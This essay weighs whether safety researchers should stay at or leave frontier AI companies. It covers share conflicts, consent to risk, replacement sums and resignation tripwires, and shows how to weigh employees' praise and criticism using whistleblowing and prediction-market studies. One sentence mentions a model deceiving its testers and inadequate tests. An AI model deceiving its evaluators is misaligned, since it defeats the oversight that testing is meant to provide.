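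A respected safety researcher who stays may also make a company look more trustworthy than it is, because outsiders judge it partly by who works there. Leaving could prevent this. *Anthropic’s leading researchers acted as moderate* similarly criticises 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, for continuing to recommend Anthropic after the company turned to commercial work for Amazon and the military.

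Carlsmith took this worry seriously and wrote his essay partly to show how far his endorsement went. He felt better about Anthropic than about some of its competitors, but he expected to worry more about misalignment than most of his new colleagues did and might have pushed harder for regulation. Many people will know only that he joined, but an insider's warning carries unusual weight, as Hubinger's support for Coxon did. Whether an employee's good name misleads the public therefore depends heavily on whether they say publicly what they think. Under Carlsmith's agreement with Anthropic, the company had to approve what he wrote about his work there, but he could write freely about everything else if he made clear that he spoke only for himself.

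#### Risks that nobody agreed to

Some people think the decision to stay or leave should not depend on its effects. Building superintelligence would expose everyone on Earth to a serious risk of death, and hardly anyone has agreed to it. If nobody may impose such a risk without consent, an employee should not help to impose it, even if a rival would do so anyway. Coxon thought companies should not decide alone whether to impose this risk, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Newport doubts that today's kind of AI agent could become superintelligent, but he still objects because unsupervised agents with hacking tools can do great harm without superintelligence.

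Carlsmith accepts most of the premises. He wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose this risk, and that medical and economic benefits do not currently justify it. In his view, the only workable defence of building superintelligence is that someone else might build it anyway. He considered the idea that each company should act as it would want all of them to act, and should therefore stop. He rejected it because some competitors say they will go ahead whatever the others do, so Anthropic's restraint would not lead them to stop.

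That reply shows that stopping alone might not make people safer, but it does not show that they have consented. Two drivers racing through a crowded street both endanger the pedestrians, and the presence of one does not give the other permission to do so. The consent objection is strongest against people who make models more capable, and much weaker against those whose work really does reduce the risk. Carlsmith thinks it is right for at least some safety researchers to work at AI companies, and names Hubinger as one whose work there seems good to him. A safety researcher has to ask whether their work mainly reduces the risk or mainly makes the people involved feel better about the AI race.

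It is also unclear what consent would look like, since eight billion people can't each be asked. A public statement called for a ban on superintelligence that would not be lifted without "strong public buy-in". Carlsmith supported a suitable global ban but had not signed it, mainly because he wanted to work out what kind of public support to require. Laws passed by elected governments would be an imperfect answer, but much better than a decision by a company's executives.

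#### Pay, friends and judgement

Another argument for leaving, and Elmore's main point, is that staying at an AI company may make employees steadily worse at judging whether to stay, so they should leave while they can still judge. People tend to believe what suits their income and their friends, and they rarely notice it. One of Elmore's readers added that almost everyone expects to influence their colleagues more than their colleagues influence them, which can't be true of everyone.

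In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, an Anthropic employee doubted that their shares much affected their thinking. They had argued internally for things that would cost the company money and could not recall thinking about their shares when they did. They worried more about the influence of having a stable, high-status job, wanting to be among those in the know, and not wanting to hurt people's feelings. Another commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. Both could be right, and the influences the employee named already give plenty of reason for concern.

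Leaving does not remove the pressures on a person's judgement, because campaigners against AI companies also have friends, donors and reputations. Carlsmith would not promise never to come to agree with his colleagues, because they might persuade him with good arguments. But he had published his main views before joining, so he and others could see how they changed. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep friends whose income does not depend on the company, which they can do without resigning.

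### The replacement calculation

Several of these arguments can be combined in a simple sum. The net effect of staying equals the person's contribution to safety, minus the contribution their replacement would make, minus any acceleration they cause beyond what the replacement would, plus their influence on the company's decisions. The numbers below are invented, and each point stands for the same small reduction in the risk of catastrophe over a year.

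| | Safety researcher | Capabilities engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Own contribution to safety | 10 | 1 |
| Replacement's contribution to safety | 6 | 0 |
| Extra acceleration | 2 | 6 |
| Influence on decisions | 1 | 1 |
| Net effect of staying | 10 − 6 − 2 + 1 = **+3** | 1 − 0 − 6 + 1 = **−4** |

The safety researcher's answer depends most on how much a replacement would contribute. If the company could hire someone who contributed 9.5 points, the net effect of staying would fall to −0.5 and the researcher would do better to leave. If nobody could fill the post, the net effect would rise to +9. The capabilities engineer's answer depends most on the extra acceleration. An engineer who was barely faster than the next candidate might add only 1 point of acceleration, which would change the net effect from −4 to +1.

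Being hard to replace is therefore a reason for a good safety researcher to stay and for a brilliant capabilities engineer to leave. The engineer can't easily justify staying by saying "someone else would do it", because that argument is most convincing from an average engineer, and frontier developers pay very high salaries to hire better ones.

Influence is the easiest estimate to misuse. If the engineer believes there is a 1% chance of someday persuading executives to make a decision worth 600 points, that adds 6 points and makes staying look good. Nobody can easily check either the probability or the value of the decision. Influence can also be negative, if the employee's reputation mainly helps the company avoid criticism. If the safety researcher's influence were scored −3 instead of +1, the researcher's total would be −1.

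The calculation also leaves out what the person would do after leaving. If the safety researcher could contribute 5 points at METR or a government institute, moving there would be better than staying, which is worth +3. Carlsmith thought that better work elsewhere was the most likely reason he would leave Anthropic. 80,000 Hours warns that the effect of replacements is usually too hard to model to count as an important factor. For example, the new hire may leave a vacancy at another safety organisation. The calculation is more useful for finding out which guess a decision depends on than for making the decision. It also doesn't address the objection that the work is wrong because nobody consented to the risk.

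### Shares as a motive

Suppose a company grants a new employee $4 million in shares, a quarter of which vest each year. If she leaves after two years, she gives up $2 million, or $6 million if the share price has tripled, although her job and her opinion of it may not have changed. Employees therefore lose more money by leaving as the company succeeds, which may also be when it becomes more dangerous.

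Employees may delay resigning until their shares vest, and Coxon was unusual in leaving Anthropic before any of his had. Once shares vest, employees no longer have to stay to receive them, but they still gain from the company's success until they sell, which can make them reluctant to criticise it even after leaving. Selling removes this motive, but staff may wait years for a chance to sell, and commonly some months more after the company lists on a stock exchange.

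Even ordinary staff are offered large sums. A reader of Carlsmith's essay put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 in late 2025. Another reader asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking shares at all, since someone helping to judge whether Claude was safe should not lose a fortune by concluding that it wasn't. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to accept the shares for now and perhaps give them up later, and said he wanted the money partly for donations and partly for security, freedom and his family. Giving the money away does not remove the conflict, because a donor who hopes to save many lives with their shares may care more about the share price than someone who wants a bigger house.

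Companies could reduce this conflict by replacing safety staff's shares with cash of equal value. If companies asked staff to refuse shares without replacing the money, staff would take a large pay cut, and Carlsmith pointed out that this might push people who are only somewhat interested in safety towards capabilities jobs. Safety researchers paid in cash could still lose their salaries for annoying executives, but recommending a delay would not directly reduce their wealth.

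### Personal tripwires

An employee who expects their judgement to drift can write down beforehand what would make them leave. One of Elmore's readers suggested making such conditions public, with yellow lines for seriously reconsidering the job and red lines for resigning.

A useful condition for leaving describes an event that a friend outside the company could recognise, such as "I will leave if executives release a model that their own safety panel voted to hold back" or "I will leave if the company forbids me to say publicly that its product could kill people." "I will leave if the company stops taking safety seriously" fails this test, because the company will never announce that it has stopped. Carlsmith gave one fairly clear condition when he wrote that he would have a strong reason to leave if he could not do the public writing he wanted to. He also said there might come a time when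 Anthropic should drop out of the race, but he did not say how anyone would recognise it.

Karnofsky has explained why he won't draw a precise line. In an interview quoted by one of Carlsmith's readers, he said, speaking only for himself, that he would not want to help build an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of malice. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether stopping would persuade governments or other companies to act. This is a reasonable approach to company strategy, but it does little to keep an individual employee's standards from drifting. Most dangerous situations will probably be unclear, and employees can easily skew their guesses about political reactions to justify staying.

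Employees who have set a line at which they would resign may move it for several reasons. The company may approach the line in small steps, none of which seems worth resigning over. By the time the company reaches it, the employee may have more shares, closer friends at work and a project that needs another six months. Colleagues who have seen the same events will have explanations for them. The employee may also decide, as Hirschman would have predicted, that a company bad enough to leave badly needs them to stay. Someone at Anthropic who had written in 2025 that they would leave if the company dropped its commitment to pause would have faced all of this on February 24, 2026, along with a long and intelligent explanation of why the commitment had been a mistake.

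Employees are sometimes right to change their conditions for quitting. They may have set them when they knew less, and Anthropic's explanation may have persuaded some people who were thinking clearly. It helps to change a condition only when nothing is about to trigger it, and to write down the reason each time. 80,000 Hours advises employees to be financially and psychologically ready to quit, since someone who has already committed next year's shares to a house is likely to find a reason to change their conditions. Giving a copy of the conditions to someone outside the industry also helps, because that person can ask why the employee is still there once a condition has been met.

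## How much an employee's judgement of the employer should count

An outsider can put five questions to any employee's opinion, whether the employee calls the company reckless or the most responsible in the industry:

- What could this person see?
- What do they gain or lose by saying it?
- Why are outsiders hearing from this person and not from a colleague?
- Did they form the view independently of their colleagues?
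- What would they have said if the opposite were true?

The value of an opinion as evidence depends on what the person would have said if the opposite were true. The other questions mostly help to answer this one. If a press officer would praise the company's safety work whether it was good or bad, the praise is worthless as evidence. A likelihood ratio measures this as how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. An observer multiplies their earlier odds by the ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

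### What a protest resignation is worth

Suppose a company has 100 safety staff. If the company is careful, each has a 1% chance in any year of resigning in public protest, perhaps over a disagreement about strategy. If it is careless, each has a 2% chance. The chance that nobody resigns in protest at the careful company in a given year is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one such resignation is about 63%. At the careless company, it is about 87%.

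The likelihood ratio is 87 divided by 63, or about 1.4. An observer who had thought the company equally likely to be careful or careless should now put the chance that it is careless at 58%. Even if careless companies had a protest resignation every year, the ratio would be only about 1.6, because careful companies have one in 63% of years.

An observer who learns that exactly one person resigned in protest in a year should think slightly better of the company, because that happens in 37% of years at the careful company and 27% at the careless one. A year with no protest is 2.8 times as likely at the careful company, but only if contracts and fear aren't keeping people quiet.

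Several resignations are much stronger evidence if each person decides alone. The chance of five or more in a year would then be 0.3% at the careful company and 5% at the careless one. Given that ratio of about 15, an observer who started at even odds would become 94% confident that the company was careless. The table shows how quickly the ratio shrinks when people influence one another or the team is larger.

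| What happens in a year | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 100 staff resigns in protest | 63% | 87% | 1.4 |
| Five or more of 100 do, each deciding alone | 0.3% | 5% | 15 |
| Five or more of 100 do, after a famous resignation triples everyone's chance | 18% | 72% | 4 |
| Five or more of 100 do, in 20 groups of five friends who leave together or not at all | 18% | 33% | 1.8 |
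| Five or more of 500 do, each deciding alone | 56% | 97% | 1.7 |

If five friends always leave together, their resignations reflect one decision, and outsiders who count them as five will badly overrate the evidence. Larger teams have more protests even when nothing is wrong, so five resignations from 500 people should worry an outsider far less than five from 100. Both corrections also apply to employees' praise. Fifty enthusiastic employees who eat lunch together may have formed their opinion as a group.

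Colleagues influence one another's judgements. From 2005 Google let its staff bet play money on questions such as whether a project would finish on time. In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) analysed the trades of 1,463 participants and exactly where their desks were. If a colleague ten feet away had bet on an outcome, a trader was 12% to 20% more likely to take the same side. People on different floors of a building agreed no more than people in different cities.

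Sitting near each other probably caused traders at Google to make similar bets. Google's American staff moved desks about every 90 days, and traders' bets did not match those of people who would become their neighbours three months later. The bets matched only after they had sat near each other. If like-minded people had chosen to sit together, their bets would probably have matched before the move too.

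### What employees can see and predict

Employees uncover a good deal of wrongdoing that auditors and regulators miss. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) found that employees revealed 19% of the frauds in its sample, auditors 14% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 6%.

Staff can also partly predict how their employer will fare. On Glassdoor, employees anonymously rate their company's business outlook for the next six months. Huang, Li and Markov (2018), in *What Do Employees Know?*, found that the average rating helped predict the company's later operating performance. It predicted bad news better than good news, and it worked better when there were more raters and they were more varied. According to FIU Business' *Are Online Employee Posts Solid Performance Indicators?*, full-time and long-serving staff gave more informative ratings than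 part-timers and newcomers.

CAIA, a professional association for investment analysts, describes a study which found that a portfolio based on employees' outlooks for their companies between 2012 and 2016 would have earned an unexplained extra return of 0.61% to 0.71% a month. Wadds' *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct* reports research, co-written by Dennis Campbell of Harvard Business School, which concluded that employees' reviews also give a good early warning of misconduct.

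These results justify taking a broad fall in staff confidence seriously. But the raters were predicting ordinary business a few months ahead, when they could already see orders falling or projects running late. Someone predicting how an AI company will treat a dangerous model in 2029 has no such early signs.

Google's internal prediction markets show where employees' forecasts tend to go wrong. Prices were fairly close to the true probabilities overall, but outcomes that were good for Google were overpriced by about 10 percentage points. In markets with two outcomes, traders on average gave the one better for Google a 46% chance, but that outcome occurred in only about 20% of trades. The optimism appeared only in forecasts of things Google's staff largely controlled, such as finishing projects and opening offices. Forecasts of demand for Google's products showed no such bias.

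This result is a reason for caution when employees say their AI company will keep its commitments. Staff control whether that happens, and Google's employees were too optimistic about questions of that kind. New recruits were the most optimistic, while experienced traders did better, and the bias faded over time. The prizes were only about $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter, so people may not have tried very hard.

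Companies can still learn from pooling such forecasts. Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) quotes a later study of markets at Google, Ford and a third firm. Ford's market predicted weekly car sales with a 25% lower mean squared error (the average of the squared forecast errors) than the company's expert. This is weak evidence that the market was better, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

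### Knowing the models and knowing the institution

An AI researcher may understand better than almost anyone how a model could deceive its testers, which is a good reason to listen when they say the tests are inadequate. That knowledge gives much less reason to accept their prediction about whether the board will stop a release. A company lawyer who has never trained a model might predict that better, because the decision depends on the directors' characters and legal powers, the company's debts and what its rivals are doing.

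Even people at the centre of an institution can misjudge it, as OpenAI's directors did when they dismissed Altman without preparing for the staff's reaction.

The American housing crash offers a more systematic test. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) examined whether the people who packaged mortgages into securities had foreseen the crash. They picked mid-level managers from the attendance list of a large 2006 industry conference and traced their personal home purchases and sales. They compared these managers with lawyers who did not specialise in property and financial analysts who did not cover housebuilders.

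During the boom of 2004 to 2006, the mortgage specialists bought second homes and moved to more expensive ones, and their housing investments did significantly worse than those of the comparison groups. If they had known that prices were about to collapse, they should have sold their homes or at least avoided buying more. Cheng and colleagues could not see all of these people's finances, so some may have protected themselves in other ways, and perhaps nobody could have identified the bubble from the information available. But on this evidence, the specialists mostly believed in the market they were helping to inflate.

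They had risked their own money and were still wrong. An AI researcher who keeps all their shares because they trust the company may be equally sincere and wrong, and so may one who gives up a fortune because they expect a disaster.

One way to judge whether someone can predict what an institution will do is to check their earlier predictions. If an employee wrote in 2024 that their company would delay a model within two years, and gave a probability, others can score that prediction. Few employees have published predictions like this. For the rest, outsiders should ask what the person saw of the decisions that matter, such as whether they sat in release meetings or watched executives respond to a failed test.

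### Shares, arguments and trust

Suppose that, if a journalist asked, 90% of employees with shares would praise a careful company and 75% would praise a careless one, and that the rest would criticise it. Praise from one employee would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, raising an observer's confidence that the company was careful from 50% to 55%. Criticism would have a ratio of 2.5 in the other direction, raising the observer's confidence that the company was careless from 50% to 71%.

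These numbers are invented too, but when people have a motive to say one thing, what they say against that motive counts for more. This can also work in a company's favour. John Schulman had just left OpenAI for a competitor when he praised OpenAI's leaders for their commitment to alignment research, so his praise counts for more than the same words from someone with OpenAI shares about to vest.

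Shares may also affect whether employees report wrongdoing. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies accused of misstating their accounts gave ordinary staff more stock options during the alleged misreporting than comparable companies did. According to Fortune (2017), the sample covered 663 firms that faced litigation between 1996 and 2011, and firms with no whistleblower had granted 78% more options than firms exposed by whistleblowers.

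Call and colleagues concluded that companies used options to discourage whistleblowing. Sloan replied in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* that the evidence was largely circumstantial. His criticism was fair, because companies chose how many options to grant, and those that granted more may have differed in other ways. AI companies give shares to nearly everyone to recruit them, so the shares are not a sign that the companies intend to discourage whistleblowing, though they could still have that effect.

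Motives can change what people believe as well as what they say. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) tested this at international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign each debater a side. Debaters became more inclined to believe factual claims that helped their side, and more confident in its position. Neither an hour of hearing the other side's arguments nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accurate answers removed the effect.

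Random assignment rules out the possibility that people had picked the side they already believed. An employee who spends a year defending a safety policy to sceptical friends may therefore end up more convinced by it than the evidence warrants, and so may a former employee who spends a year giving interviews about how dangerous the company is. The effect was smaller among debaters than in laboratory experiments, so it is a reason to discount such people's confidence somewhat, but not to ignore them.

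In real life, people also choose their employer. Many join a company because they already trust it, while those who distrust it turn the job down. If 90% of new recruits arrive believing that the company is careful, and they learn little in their first few months, about 90% will say it is careful whether or not that is true. Their praise mostly repeats the reputation that attracted them, so outsiders who already know that reputation learn almost nothing from it.

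A change of mind is more informative. A recruit who arrived trusting the company and lost that trust, as Coxon did at Anthropic, has probably reacted to something, although it may have been an argument rather than an event. A sceptic who joined and was won over would be equally informative. Long-serving staff have seen more than newcomers, but their views are harder to interpret because many of the colleagues who lost faith in the company have already left. Those who remain will tend to approve of it even if it has got worse.

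Fame also affects which companies attract accusations. *Whistle-Blowing* (Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, 2010) found that the whistleblowers it studied tended to accuse large, growing, successful and highly regarded firms. Reporters take far more interest in a resignation from OpenAI than in one from Mistral, so a longer list of public critics is poor evidence that OpenAI is worse.

### How often accusations prove right

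Bowen and colleagues examined 218 cases between 1989 and 2004 in which employees accused companies of financial misconduct. In 81 of them the press reported the accusation. University of Georgia's *Business study shows that when a whistle blows, stock market investors sound* gives the results for those companies and for similar companies that nobody had accused:

| Within three years | Accused in the press | Similar companies |
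|---|---|---|
| Faced a lawsuit for financial misconduct | 26.9% | 11.9% |
| Had to correct their published accounts | 17.9% | 7.5% |

An accusation in the press therefore multiplied the odds of a lawsuit by about 2.7, and the odds of corrected accounts by about the same. That makes it stronger evidence than the single resignation in the invented example, but much weaker than five independent resignations. Corrected accounts are the better test of wrongdoing, because bad publicity alone can lead to a lawsuit. More than four in five of the accused companies never corrected their accounts, though some of them may have done wrong without anyone proving it.

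In the other 137 cases, employees had complained to a federal agency but the press had not reported it. Those companies did not face more lawsuits or corrections than similar ones. Journalists may have picked out the better-founded accusations, or the coverage may have produced some of the consequences. Either way, the results for the press cases should not be applied to every complaint from an unhappy employee.

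Employees' internal complaints are far more numerous. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), from a firm that sells reporting systems, covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The typical organisation found 44% of the allegations it resolved to be at least partly correct. It upheld 50% of allegations from people who gave their names and 34% of anonymous ones. Across all organisations, investigators upheld 69% of reports about product quality and safety, but only 16% of those about retaliation.

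A faulty product is easier to examine than a manager's motives, which probably explains part of that gap. But employers are also judging their own conduct in retaliation cases, and a finding of retaliation embarrasses the people in charge. A survey of 134 Australian companies by the country's corporate regulator, ASIC (2025), gives another reason for caution. The companies upheld an average of 24% of disclosures, but the few that usually finished an investigation in under three weeks upheld only 15%, perhaps because they investigated less thoroughly.

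Managers were 47.7% more likely to uphold an internal report about something the employee had heard from others than one about something the employee had experienced, according to an analysis of more than two million reports at over 1,000 American companies described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019). The researchers suggested that this was because people seldom pass on someone else's petty grievance.

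However, a manager's decision to uphold a report shows only that the manager believed it. In *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that added experiments, managers trusted first-hand reports less than second-hand ones because they suspected self-interest. That suspicion may have been justified, or it may have led them to dismiss true complaints from the people best placed to know. When an employee of an AI company repeats a colleague's claim, an outsider should try to find the colleague rather than dismiss the claim just because it is second-hand.

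### What makes testimony strong

A former employee could honestly write that "leadership doesn't take safety seriously" about a careless company, or about a careful one with a single stubborn executive. Suppose the employee instead writes that on May 3 a named manager cancelled the second round of biological tests on a model, and that the test log records the cancellation. If this is false, the company can quickly refute it and the writer's reputation will suffer. People are therefore much less likely to make such a claim when it is false, which makes the likelihood ratio higher.

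Praise can be just as specific. An employee might say that their team asked for six more weeks of testing, that the launch moved from April 2 to May 14, and that the emails give the team's request as the reason. This would be far better evidence that the company is careful than a hundred colleagues saying that everyone cares.

An employee's account is more credible if the employee loses by giving it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged cases of corporate fraud and found that employees who exposed fraud seemed to lose outright by doing so, except where the law gave them a share of the money recovered. Such rewards don't necessarily attract false accusations, though. In American healthcare, where they are common, the study found that they had not led to an excessive number of frivolous lawsuits.

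Employees who speak against their own interest are less likely to be lying, but they can still be mistaken, like the mortgage specialists who lost money on their own houses. Documents help with both problems, since an email or a test log written at the time doesn't depend on anyone's memory or motives. They can mislead if the person who releases them leaves some out. An email in which a manager refuses a test looks different if the manager approved the test the next morning, so it helps to ask for the whole exchange and to notice which side is willing to publish it.
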